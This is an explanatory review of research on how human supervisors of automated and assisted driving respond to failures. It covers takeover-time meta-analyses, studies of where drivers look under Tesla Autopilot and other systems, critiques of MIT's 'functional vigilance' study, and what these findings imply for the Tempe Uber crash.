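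Operators also have more at stake than the volunteers because they can kill someone or lose their jobs. Few would assume that an object in the road was harmless. Those who test immature software see it fail regularly, which should keep their expectations of it realistic.

Other parts of the job make a late response more likely. The Volvo drivers came to trust the car after it drove well for half an hour, and an operator may have watched a test vehicle drive well for months. Some Volvo drivers saw the bag but made the mistake of waiting to see what the car would do. Test operators under a "no heroes" policy do much the same thing on purpose many times a day. The policy makes sense only if operators know when to stop waiting, and some of the Volvo drivers realized too late that they needed to act.

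Trained operators probably miss fewer failures than the Volvo drivers did, at least while the software still fails often. This advantage is much less certain to last as the software improves. Koopman (2019), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls it "dangerously incorrect" to assume that companies can relax supervision as the technology matures.

Measuring the probability that a trained operator misses a fault would take a large experiment. Each operator can be surprised only once or twice, so the number of useful trials is close to the number of operators. If 24 operators each faced one unexpected fault and all corrected it, the true miss probability could still be as high as 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 operators with no misses, compared with the 254 operators at Uber's Tempe center alone.

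Operators on a closed course expect the instructor to inject a fault, so they will probably do better there than on an ordinary shift. Injecting one on an ordinary shift would be a fairer test, but the fault would endanger other road users unless the software or someone else on board could cancel it in time.

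## Meta-analyses of takeover time in simulators

In most takeover experiments, the car alerts the driver to take control. Several teams have statistically combined the results of these experiments in meta-analyses. The pooled figures show how fast people act after an alert, but responding to alerts is only part of a safety operator's job.

### A typical trial

The participant sits in a driving simulator, practices with the automation for a few minutes, and then lets the car drive itself. Most experimenters assign a side task to draw the participant's attention away from the road. In the 36 papers that Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, the most common side tasks were games, including Tetris and Candy Crush. Other participants read, answered e-mail or watched videos.

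The car then issues a takeover request, usually a sound and often also a message on a display. In 20 of the 36 papers, an obstacle such as a broken-down car or roadworks blocked the lane. Each trial has a time budget, which runs from the request until the car would hit the obstacle or reach the point where the automation stops working. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, some participants had a budget of 7 seconds at 120 km/h (75 mph), so the request came 233 meters before the hazard.

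The participant looks up, works out what is wrong, moves their hands and feet to the controls, and brakes or steers. Researchers can time each of these steps, but they usually report only takeover time, which ends at the first braking or steering input. Many researchers count an input only when the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10% of its travel. Some also record how hard the participant brakes or swerves, how close the car comes to the obstacle, and whether it crashes.

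### What goes into the average

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of the meta-analyses. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The studies produced 520 mean takeover times, one for each experimental condition, so an experiment comparing people playing a game with people doing nothing would contribute two.

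Zhang and colleagues weighted every mean equally, whether it came from 20 people or 100, so that a few large experiments would not dominate the result. Ten studies reported only medians. A few slow people pull the mean above the median, so the researchers multiplied those medians by 1.123, the typical ratio of mean to median in 14 studies that gave both.

The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The extremes come from very different tasks. In one experiment, people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest condition, participants had a 60-second countdown and took over after about 20 seconds.

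The mean takeover times for different conditions have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. This doesn't measure variation between people, and the slowest person in a trial could be far slower than the trial's mean. People who never responded are usually missing from the data.

### What makes a takeover faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues analyzed the means in three ways. The within-study analysis subtracted one condition's mean from another's in the same experiment, so it can show that a factor causes a difference. The between-study analysis compared conditions across all 129 studies, which provided more data, but the experiments differed in many ways at once. The mixed-effects model estimated several factors together and gave each study its own baseline.

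The table shows how many seconds each change adds to the mean takeover time. The last two columns are differences between averages the researchers report.

| Change | Within studies | Between studies | Mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time available, or lower urgency | +1.35 | +1.70 | +1.28 |
| Holding a device during the side task | +1.33 | +1.07 | +0.56 |
| Visual side task | +0.29 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
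| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Alert with a sound | −1.41 | +0.47 | −0.51 |
| Any alert instead of none | −0.58 | +0.35 | Not in the final model |
| Other traffic | +0.49 | +0.26 | +0.43 |

Alerts shorten takeover time within studies but seem to lengthen it between studies, probably because experimenters who gave no alert tended to use Level 2 automation, where participants were already supposed to be watching the road. The within-study figures are more reliable here, although the 1.41-second figure for sound comes from a comparison with purely visual alerts in at most five studies.

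According to the abstract of the 2019 paper, all three methods showed benefits from audible alerts and from previous takeovers. This claim is too strong because the between-study averages showed the opposite for audible alerts, and only the within-study analysis tested previous takeovers. The three methods did give consistent results for urgency, handheld devices and visual tasks.

Holding a device probably slows people because they have to put it down and move their arms. In a separate experiment, Zhang's team found that moving the arms back to the wheel took longer than perceiving and understanding the alert. The meta-analysis *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), which covers 42 papers, also finds the longest delays for tasks that combine looking, thinking and handling something. At 45 mph, a car travels 37 to 88 feet in the extra 0.56 to 1.33 seconds for a handheld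 device.

Participants took control a second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. These effects make the overall mean takeover time misleadingly short, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. Safety operators have had plenty of practice at taking over, but they don't know that something will go wrong in the next few minutes.

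Age made no consistent difference to takeover time. Six experiments compared younger and older drivers, in one case with mean ages of 20 and 70, and *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) gives the average difference as only 0.10 seconds. Across studies, older groups had somewhat longer takeover times, but they had also taken part in different kinds of experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time depends largely on how soon people choose to act, and that cautious older drivers may choose to act early.

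The mixed-effects model can also predict a takeover time for a given set of conditions. It works with the natural logarithm of the mean:

ln(takeover time) = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3 or higher) − 0.213 (audible alert) − 0.180 (vibrating alert) + 0.098 (visual task) + 0.231 (handheld device) − 0.466 (high urgency) + 0.182 (other traffic)

Each term applies only if its condition is present. The most common set-up was Level 3 automation, an audible alert, a visual task on a fixed screen and high urgency. Its terms add up to 0.766, which gives a takeover time of e^0.766, or 2.15 seconds.

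A safety operator's task is closer to Level 2 automation in an urgent situation, with no side task and no audible or vibrating alert. The predicted log takeover time is then 1.062 − 0.466 = 0.596, or about 1.8 seconds. If the operator is looking at a handheld phone, the prediction rises to about 2.5 seconds. Both predictions have limited support in the data, since only 34 of the 520 means came from conditions with no alert.

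### Other reviews of takeover time

The other reviews report similar averages. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) covered 25 studies. According to Zhang and colleagues, takeover times in those studies averaged 2.96 seconds and ranged from 1.14 to 15. The 150 means that Soares and colleagues extracted from their 36 papers averaged 2.6 seconds, and three-quarters of them fell between 1.5 and 3.5. The reviews draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

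Soares and colleagues also sorted their 150 mean takeover times into four groups by experimental design. One group of 15 came mostly from simple simulators, with no alert and no compulsory side task. It had the shortest times, averaging 1.55 seconds, perhaps because those participants had little to do except watch the road. That average is reasonably close to the 1.8 seconds that Zhang's model predicts for an operator.

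*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) covers only Level 3 automation. According to Shi and Bengler (2022), Weaver and DeLucia tested the effects of time budgets, side tasks and the information drivers receive during a takeover. Karimi (2025) cites their review for the finding that short time budgets make takeovers faster but worse. The restriction to Level 3 makes the results harder to apply to safety operators, who are never allowed to look away.

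### The Athens percentages

Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis of the National Technical University of Athens reviewed 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 automation. Their model predicts mean takeover time from several features of an experiment and gives larger studies more weight. Sekadakis's doctoral thesis, *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, contains the equation, and his slides presenting the thesis (2026) add the percentages and reference conditions.

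| Change from the reference condition | Percentage change | Change in the model, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alert instead of no alert | −64.7 | −4.08 |
| Urgent takeover instead of non-urgent | +36.7 | +2.32 |
| Head-up display instead of a conventional dashboard | −14.8 | −0.93 |
| Unequal numbers of men and women instead of equal | +14.3 | +0.90 |
| One more lane in each direction | +14.2 | +0.90 |
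| Light traffic instead of free flow | −10.8 | −0.68 |
| One more second of time budget | +1.8 | +0.11 |
| One more year of average age | +0.5 | +0.03 |

The model found no significant difference between Level 2 and Level 3, and the effect of age narrowly missed significance.

All eight percentages match the model's change in seconds divided by about 6.3. That is roughly the takeover time, in seconds, that the equation predicts for a non-urgent takeover with no alert on a road with two lanes each way. The slides instead apply nearly all the percentages to a mean takeover time of 2.62 seconds, so an alert appears to cut it to 0.93 seconds. This is implausibly fast, since takeovers with an alert average 2.75 seconds in Zhang's data. With the 6.3-second baseline, an alert cuts takeover time to 2.2 seconds, which is much closer to what the other reviews report.

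The same reading explains an inconsistency in the slides, which list a 14.2 percent increase in takeover time for an extra lane but show it rising from 2.62 to 3.52 seconds, or 34 percent. In that row alone, Sekadakis seems to have added the model's 0.90 seconds directly.

A more serious problem is that urgency lengthens takeovers in the Athens model but shortens them in all three of Zhang's analyses. Sekadakis attributes the delay to the mental load of an urgent decision. That is possible, particularly as his model holds the time budget constant, so drivers in urgent and non-urgent scenes have the same number of seconds. But the model also compares different experiments with one another, and that kind of comparison made alerts look harmful in Zhang's between-study figures. Zhang's within-study result, that drivers take over faster when they have less time, is better evidence.

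The four-second benefit of an alert deserves similar caution. The 51 studies focus on takeover requests, so the model's data probably included few conditions without an alert. The studies' results also vary far more than chance would explain, and the model accounts for only about 68 percent of that variation.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first input, such as turning the wheel 2 degrees, so it may be a poor indicator of whether the driver avoids a crash. In the review by Soares and colleagues, two groups had almost equal mean takeover times, 2.54 and 2.64 seconds, but participants crashed in 15.4 percent of trials in one group and 1.7 percent in the other. Compulsory side tasks were more common in the group with more crashes. The comparison is rough because only 8 of the 36 papers reported crashes, and the two groups supplied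 only 18 crash rates in total.

Sekadakis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking, sharper swerving and less steady lane-keeping. NRSO, the university's road safety observatory, also lists a moderate increase in crash rates among the significant findings, but according to the slides, that correlation was not statistically significant. Urgency probably explains much of the pattern, since a driver close to an obstacle has to react quickly and brake or swerve hard.

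In his own simulator experiment, Sekadakis compared a basic warning system with a more elaborate one that added a countdown, a vibrating steering wheel and more information on the head-up display. The 19 drivers with the elaborate system took over in 4.65 seconds, compared with 3.64 seconds for the 20 with the basic one. Yet the drivers with the elaborate system noticed the request sooner and had fewer close calls, so they seem to have used the extra second to prepare.

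Researchers have not settled on a measure of takeover quality. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, say that the lack of standard measures makes it hard to combine findings. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, found 38 indicators in the literature.

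Liang and colleagues also estimated how much of a takeover happens after the first input by subtracting the takeover times in experiments from the time budgets recommended by the same experimenters. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the remainder averaged 6 seconds. The remainder is a crude figure because experimenters could recommend only budgets close to those they had tried, but the experimenters evidently thought drivers needed much more time than it takes to touch the brake.

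### People answer faster when they have less time

Eriksson and Stanton found that average takeover time rose with the time budget in the experiments they reviewed, as Zhang and colleagues report:

| Time budget (seconds) | Mean takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 2.69 |
| 7 | 3.04 |

Zhang and colleagues explain this with Heikki Summala's 2000 distinction between how fast drivers can brake and how fast they are motivated to brake. A driver with plenty of time can check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking the wheel. In an experiment, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing was wrong and there was no hurry. The drivers took substantially longer than participants in earlier published studies.

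Part of the effect may come from the way researchers record the times. Suppose five drivers would need 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 seconds to respond. With a budget of 10 seconds, all five respond and the mean is 3.2 seconds. With a budget of 3.5 seconds, the two slowest crash before they act. If the researcher leaves them out, the mean falls to 2 seconds, although no driver responded faster.

The effect of the time budget on takeover time also varies between experiments. In the 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, mean takeover time was 2.10 seconds with a 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second one. But Liang and colleagues list another experiment in which takeover times were almost the same with 4-second and 7-second budgets, and one in which people with more time were slightly faster.

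A company therefore can't conclude from the 2.72-second average that an operator with 2.5 seconds would usually be too late, because the operator might well hurry. The short means from urgent trials don't prove that everyone can respond in time either, since they may leave out the people who didn't.

### Takeover times and the Tempe crash

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator in Tempe had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Elaine Herzberg and start responding. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is within that range, but the average gives little indication of how many people would have been too slow.

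Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, so takeover times vary more in conditions where drivers are slower on average. They warn that their data cannot show how much time is safe, because crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

A rough estimate of the tail is still possible. Liang and colleagues list 28 conditions from three experiments, with means that average 2.7 seconds and standard deviations that average 1.2. The standard deviation is therefore about 44 percent of the mean. If individual times follow a lognormal curve, a skewed shape that often fits response times, the calculation for the overall mean goes as follows:

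- The spread of the logarithms is σ = √ln(1 + 0.44²), or about 0.42.
- The median is 2.72 ÷ √(1 + 0.44²), or about 2.5 seconds.
- One driver in 20 takes longer than 2.5 × e^(1.645 × 0.42), or about 5 seconds.

The table applies the same method to three different means.

| Conditions | Mean (seconds) | One in 20 takes longer than | Slower than 2 seconds | Slower than 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
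| All conditions in Zhang's data | 2.72 | 5.0 seconds | 70% | 13% |
| Urgent conditions only | 2.25 | 4.1 seconds | 53% | 6% |
| Zhang's model for a driver watching the road, with no side task and no audible or vibrating alert | 1.8 | 3.3 seconds | 33% | 2% |

The tail in the first row is realistic. In one experiment on Liang's list, takeover times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds with a time budget of 10 seconds.

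The last row is closest to an attentive operator's situation. On those figures, nearly everyone who responded would have started to respond within 4 seconds, but a third would have missed a 2-second limit. The NTSB's inputs imply a limit of 2.7 seconds from the later starting point, and about one in eight would have been too slow to meet it. None of the rows describes Rafaela Vasquez, who looked up about 1 second before impact.

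Operators might take over faster than these estimates because they keep their hands and feet near the controls. Zhang and colleagues included only experiments in which participants had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and excluded four records that required at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers of real cars may also respond faster than people in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds, but that average omits cases in which the driver never took over.

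However, the NTSB's window is based on the operator braking hard, while in a trial, pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down counts as a takeover. An operator who pressed the pedal gently at 2 seconds and then hesitated would have a good takeover time but might still have hit Herzberg.

The window also looks short compared with the time budgets that experimenters recommend. They measure up to the moment of collision, and by that measure an operator in Tempe had between 3.9 and 5.6 seconds from the time Herzberg came into view. The recommendations that Liang and colleagues collected range from 5 to 15 seconds, but most are for drivers busy with something else, so an operator already watching the road should need less.

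### When no useful alert comes

Uber's car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The shortest mean takeover time in any of Zhang's 520 conditions was 0.69 seconds, so the alert came too late for an operator to take over.

In a trial, the takeover request prompts the driver to look up, signals that the automation will not deal with the problem, and comes early enough for most people to act. A safety operator without an alert has to recognize from the scene and the car's behavior that there is a problem the automation will not deal with, and do so in time to act. Many of the Volvo test-track drivers failed to do this even though they were looking at the object.

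The reviews include some experiments without an alert, in which researchers measure takeover time from when the danger becomes visible or the car begins to drive incorrectly. Soares and colleagues found six such papers out of 36, plus one that tested drivers both with and without an alert. In one of the six, by DeGuzman and colleagues, drivers who met a known limit of the system watched the road more beforehand and took over sooner than drivers who met a malfunction. This supports briefing operators on what the current software does badly, but also suggests that operators will be slower when the software fails in a new way.

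The largest meta-analysis, by Zhang and colleagues, leaves out the situation that most resembles the Tempe crash. It excluded 16 records in which an alert and a visible hazard appeared at different moments, because it was unclear which one the driver had responded to. In one of those experiments, the obstacle was visible for 3 seconds before the alert. The exclusion makes sense for measuring takeover time, but a test car that has misjudged a hazard may well give its alert only after the operator has had a chance to see the problem, or give no alert at all.

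Takeover time therefore supplies only one part of the miss probability. Let q be the share of failures in which the operator never realizes that they must act, and t the share of the remaining failures in which they act too late. The miss probability is then:

q + (1 − q)t

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 10 percent. With 4 seconds available, the last row of the table above gives a t of 2 percent, and the operator misses about 12 percent of failures. Nearly all of those misses come from q, which takeover trials do not measure. With only 2 seconds, t is 33 percent and the operator misses about 40 percent of failures, so takeover speed matters much more.

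The meta-analyses also contain little evidence on how q or t changes over a shift. Zhang and colleagues could not include the length of automated driving as a factor because many papers did not report it. One experiment in the review by Soares and colleagues found that people reacted later and swerved more sharply after a longer automated drive, even though they had an alert.

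## Where drivers look while driver assistance steers

Naturalistic driving studies use in-car cameras to record what people choose to look at on their everyday drives. In a takeover trial, by contrast, the researcher decides what people are doing when the alert sounds, often by giving them a game to play. Most of the naturalistic studies concern partial automation, which the driver has to supervise much as a safety operator does.

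### How researchers record glances

Much of the evidence comes from the Advanced Vehicle Technology study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Wang and Zhou (2026) report in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* that the study covers 122 participants and 511,000 miles. In one part of it, described by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer in *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, fourteen people from the Boston area each borrowed a Cadillac for a month. Four cameras filmed the driver's face, the cabin, the instrument panel and the road ahead at 30 frames per second, while a computer logged the car's movements and the state of the automation.

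Coders then classified the driver's gaze in each video frame as directed at the road, the instrument panel, the mirrors and side windows, or the "down and center stack", which combines the central touchscreen with anything in the driver's lap, such as a phone. By the usual definition, a glance begins when the eyes start moving toward an area and ends when they leave it. The coders also recorded how many hands were on the wheel.

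Frame-by-frame coding is slow, so researchers code only short clips. Gershon and colleagues analyzed the 10 seconds before and after each of 187 events, which is about 112,000 frames but only 62 minutes of driving. The categories are also broad. A driver reading a billboard through the windshield counts as looking at the road, and a driver checking the map on the touchscreen is coded the same as one reading a text message.

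To measure how automation affects where drivers look, researchers also need to know where they look without it. Many compare the seconds before a driver switches the automation off with the seconds after, which keeps the driver, the car and the road the same. But Wang and Zhou list turns, lane changes, stops at intersections and vehicles ahead as reasons for switching it off, and all of these require the driver to look around. Some of the extra attention after the switch may therefore come from the maneuver. On the other hand, drivers may start paying attention shortly before they switch, which would make the automation's effect look smaller than it is.

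### Tesla owners on the highway

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examined 290 non-emergency occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot on a highway. With Autopilot on, drivers' off-road glances were longer than after they took over, and they made fewer of the off-road glances that driving requires, such as looks at the mirrors. Their most frequent and longest off-road glances were down or toward the center screen, and 22 percent of these lasted more than 2 seconds. ScienceAlert reported that only 4 percent did after the switch to manual driving.

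ScienceAlert also said the study used data from almost 500,000 miles of travel. That is the distance covered by the recordings the 290 episodes came from, so the figure makes the sample sound much larger than it was.

Morando and colleagues used two Bayesian mixed models to describe these glances, one for how long a glance lasts and one for where the eyes go next. A mixed model allows for differences between drivers, so that one person with unusual habits does not distort the general pattern. A Bayesian model gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful with only 290 episodes. By repeatedly drawing a glance location and duration from the models, the researchers generated artificial glance sequences that reproduced the pattern they had observed across drivers. An engineer could use such sequences to check how often a driver monitoring rule, such as Ford's 5-second limit,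 would trigger an alert.

The length of glances at the road barely changed with Autopilot on, so drivers did not make up for the longer looks away. A short calculation shows the consequence. Drivers nearly always look back at the road before looking anywhere else, so on-road and off-road glances roughly alternate. If they last a and b seconds on average, the share of time spent looking at the road is:

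a/(a + b)

A driver who alternates 4-second looks at the road with 1-second looks away watches the road 80 percent of the time. If the looks away grow to 1.5 seconds, the share falls to 73 percent. The driver would then need 6-second looks at the road to get back to 80 percent.

Some of the problem may be specific to Tesla. Two earlier studies of other cars with similar assistance found a lower figure for long glances down or toward the center controls, 8 to 11 percent, according to *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*, a news report on cars.com. A Tesla's large touchscreen, which controls much of the car, could explain the difference. But the studies involved different drivers on different roads, and the report doesn't make clear whether the 8 to 11 percent is a share of all glances or only of those toward the lap and center controls.

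### How quickly attention changes

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* studied 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after switching Autopilot on, the drivers glanced down and toward the center screen more and spent more time with no hands on the wheel. Both behaviors stayed high until the drivers were about to switch it off. If drivers looked away because monitoring gradually tired them, their off-road glances should have increased as the trip went on.

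The study's abstract reports these changes as "above 18%" for the glances and 32 percent for hands-free driving. It omits the figures for manual driving, so the 18 percent could be either the size of the increase or the level the glances reached. The 32 percent could be a rise in percentage points or a relative increase, which would be much smaller, so the timing of the changes is more useful than their reported size.

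Depletion is a poor fit for an immediate change, since attention doesn't run out in the first seconds. Sampling explains it better, because people look less often at a machine they expect to work. These owners had presumably formed that expectation on earlier trips with Autopilot. The result doesn't rule out a further decline over hours, but it suggests that frequent breaks alone would not stop people from looking away.

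Long glances also come in groups. In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) filmed 10 people who commuted in a Tesla Model S along a busy interstate for a week, and asked them to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable. The drivers spent 74 percent of their glance time on the road ahead and 13 percent on the instrument panel. They were probably supervising Autopilot for some of the time they looked at the panel, because it shows what Autopilot is doing.

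With Autopilot on, single glances were longer, and so was the longest total time a driver spent looking away within one cluster of glances. A cluster is a run of glances away from the road with brief looks ahead in between, as when someone types an address a few letters at a time. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation makes drivers more willing to take unusually long looks away. The San Antonio driver's glances at the navigation screen just before his crash formed such a cluster.

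### Smaller changes in Volvos and Mercedes

An eye tracker can replace the coders, which lets researchers analyze much longer recordings. Morando, Victor and Dozza analyzed 163 hours of driving in ten Volvos in western Sweden for *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* (2019). The tracker recorded only whether the driver was looking inside an oval area around the road ahead. The researchers kept straight stretches driven above 60 km/h (37 mph) and excluded hard braking and collision warnings.

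With adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping aid on, the drivers spent slightly less time looking at the road ahead. About 4 percent of off-road glances lasted more than 2 seconds, and the difference between assisted and manual driving narrowly missed statistical significance. The assistance was much more basic than Autopilot. It steered only when the car approached a lane marking, so the drivers still had to steer most of the time, which may be why they did not look away for much longer.

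Drivers paid more attention to the road when the vehicle ahead was within 50 meters, but the increase was smaller with assistance on. Assisted cars also followed more closely, with a median gap of 1.12 seconds compared with 1.38 in manual driving. If the car ahead braked and the cruise control failed to respond, the driver would have had less time to react. Drivers generally looked at the road more at night, with or without assistance.

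One of the Swedish results is puzzling because drivers using assistance looked at the road for longer at a time but spent less of their total time looking at it. The researchers explain that the share of time also depends on how often people look. That can't be the whole explanation, because the study counted gaze as either on the road or off it, so the two kinds of glance alternate and occur about equally often. The way the researchers processed the data may explain more. For glance length, they gave each driver equal weight and discarded glances cut off by the start or end of a recording. For the share of time, they kept those glances and compared thousands of driving segments.

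Differences between drivers could also explain the Swedish results. Eight drivers supplied the manual data and 12 the assisted data, but only 3 were in both groups. The Tesla comparisons are stronger in this respect because they compare the same driver before and after the switch.

*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) uses eye-tracking data collected from over 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles between February 2022 and February 2023. It compares the data with a model of a driver who divides attention optimally between the road and a touchscreen. The model predicted slightly longer glances inside the car than real drivers made with lane centering on, and slightly shorter ones with it off. Real drivers therefore changed their glance length less between the two conditions than the model predicted. The paper attributes the mismatch to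 the traffic and pedestrians that real drivers encounter.

The Mercedes fleet provides limited evidence about professional testers because employees also used the cars for commuting and leisure. The dataset contains no personal information, so there is no obvious way to separate a tester at work from an engineer driving home.

No one seems to have published a comparable glance study of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). This gap is important because that system, like most test cars with safety operators, drives on city streets, while nearly all the glance studies took place on highways.

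### When the automation switches itself off

Drivers usually choose when to switch off Autopilot, but a driver assistance system can also switch itself off unexpectedly. The 14 Cadillac drivers used Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways and uses a camera to track the direction of their head. It switched itself off 265 times in 5,514 miles, or about once every 21 miles. The causes included partial system failures, construction zones and drivers accelerating too hard.

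The first four rows of the table cover roughly the 5 seconds before and after the disengagement, and the last two cover 10 seconds on each side.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the road | 83% | 68% |
| Looking at the instrument panel | 8% | 27% |
| Looking down or at the center screen | 5% | 2% |
| No hands on the wheel | About 75% | 21% |
| Average glance down or at the center screen | 1.34 seconds | 0.89 seconds |
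| Long looks at the road (85th percentile) | 6.63 seconds | 1.77 seconds |

The drivers stopped whatever else they were doing and took hold of the wheel, but they looked at the road less than before. Gershon and colleagues think they were looking at the instrument panel to find out what the automation was doing. A few seconds of looking at the panel was probably safe in these cases, since cruise control stayed on in 89 percent of the disengagements. A safety operator needs to look at the road first when the automation disengages in front of a hazard. A spoken alert that named the problem might spare the operator from reading the panel, though the study did not test one.

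Drivers with no hands on the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it. At 65 mph, a car travels 57 feet in the extra 0.6 seconds. Drivers chose where to keep their hands, so those holding the wheel may also have already been more alert.

These drivers looked down or at the center screen far less than Vasquez, who spent 34 percent of her time looking toward the bottom of the console. The Cadillac's camera triggers alerts when the driver seems inattentive, which probably helped. But MIT had also excluded anyone who had been in a police-reported crash or received two traffic convictions in the past year, and had given the rest an hour and a half of training.

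### The "functional vigilance" study

The same MIT program produced the best-known evidence that Autopilot users pay enough attention. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and his colleagues reported that drivers who used Autopilot for 34.8 percent of their miles handled every difficult situation in time.

The researchers measured what they called functional vigilance. Their definition, quoted in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, covers both detecting critical signals and judging when and where to let the automation drive. By this definition, drivers who read a message on an empty straight road can still be vigilant if they look up in time and take over before any roadworks.

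To measure it, the researchers reviewed 18,928 occasions when Autopilot disengaged and found 8,729 "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash. Several people judged whether the driver had responded in time, and continued until they agreed. They found no late response. Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives a slightly lower total of 8,682 and the following breakdown:

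| Driver's response | Share of tricky situations |
|---|---|
| Acted before the situation developed | 90.6% |
| Responded promptly once it had | 4.5% |
| Responded slowly or missed it | 0% |
| Other | 4.9% |

The drivers responded in time in all of the thousands of cases studied, but the method made misses hard to find. The researchers started from disengagements, and a driver who doesn't notice a problem doesn't disengage. Suppose Autopilot users meet 10,000 tricky situations. In 9,000, they are watching and take over. In the other 1,000, they are looking at a phone, and Autopilot handles the situation every time. Someone who reviews only the disengagements will see 9,000 timely responses and none of the 1,000 lapses.

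The method would have detected a driver who looked up late and braked hard. It found no such cases, which suggests that narrow escapes were rare among these drivers.

Few of the cases tested whether drivers could respond to a surprise. In nine out of ten, the driver had acted early, for example by taking over before a difficult stretch. Only 4.5 percent, or about 390 cases, involved a prompt response to something that had already begun. With no misses in 390 independent trials, the true miss probability could still be as high as about 0.8 percent, or one in 130, at 95 percent confidence. But the same drivers appear many times, so these trials were not independent.

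In The Drive, Edward Niedermeyer objects mainly to the choice of drivers. MIT recruited Tesla owners partly through social networks and online forums, where, he argues, many people admire the company or own its stock. The drivers knew they were on camera in a study of a product they liked, so they had a reason to drive carefully. He also points out that the dataset contained no crashes and that the paper had not been peer reviewed. His complaint about screening and extra training is less relevant because it concerns people who borrowed MIT's cars, not owners who drove their own.

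Niedermeyer discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that the article gave Fridman no space to respond. He credits Fridman's team with warning that their drivers were unusually comfortable with technology and included no teenagers, and that problems might develop over a longer period. He criticizes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, most harshly, for quoting the result without these caveats. Niedermeyer notes that Musk himself had said serious Autopilot crashes almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. This is weaker evidence that experience leads to crashes than it seems, since experienced users probably also drive most of the miles.

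*Unpacking The MIT Autopilot Study*, an episode of the podcast Autonocast, says the finding contradicts all existing research on how people interact with automation. Niedermeyer co-hosts the podcast, so the episode is not an independent second opinion. The claim is also too strong, because people in the laboratory caught the automation's failures well when they had no other task or when its reliability kept changing.

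Fridman's team suggested that Autopilot's flaws had helped keep the drivers alert. The figures support this, since a driver who has to step in several times an hour has good reason to keep watching. Based on the total of 323,384 miles in Slashdot's summary, the drivers covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot and met a tricky situation roughly every 13 miles, or about every 13 minutes at highway speed. Uber's test cars reportedly needed help about as often.

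The glance studies and the functional vigilance study do not really conflict, because a long glance leads to a miss only if something goes wrong during it, and drivers can choose quiet moments to look away. That is reasonable when they can see hazards coming, such as roadworks or merging traffic. It fails when a quiet moment turns dangerous without warning, as it did for the Mountain View driver when Autopilot steered him out of his lane. The 290 disengagements that Morando and colleagues studied came from ordinary highway driving, in which the long glances had no bad consequences.

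### From glances to crash risk

None of these studies directly measured crash risk. Researchers focus on 2-second glances away from the road because they are associated with a higher crash risk in ordinary driving. But Morando, Victor and Dozza note that a glance's timing matters more than its length, and that a short glance can also lead to a crash.

The 2-second threshold may not apply to a car that steers itself. In a manually driven car, a driver who looks down for 3 seconds may drift out of the lane or fail to see the car ahead braking. Partial automation usually steers and brakes in these situations, so the same glance is probably less dangerous most of the time, but it is just as dangerous, or more so, in the rare seconds when the automation fails. Whether drivers are safer overall depends on how much more they look away and how often the system fails, and the glance studies didn't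 measure how often it fails.

Samples of 10 to 17 drivers are too small to show how common the worst habits are. If one driver in 20 regularly watched videos at the wheel, a study of 14 people would have about an even chance of including none of them. Volunteers who know they are being filmed are also less likely to behave that way.

Larger datasets tend to lack footage of the driver's face. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 clips recorded as drivers took over from assistance systems, contributed by 364 drivers in 99 car models, but the clips show only the road ahead. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had started to act before the system disengaged. Pressing the brake is a common way to switch such a system off, so this doesn't show that they anticipated the problem.

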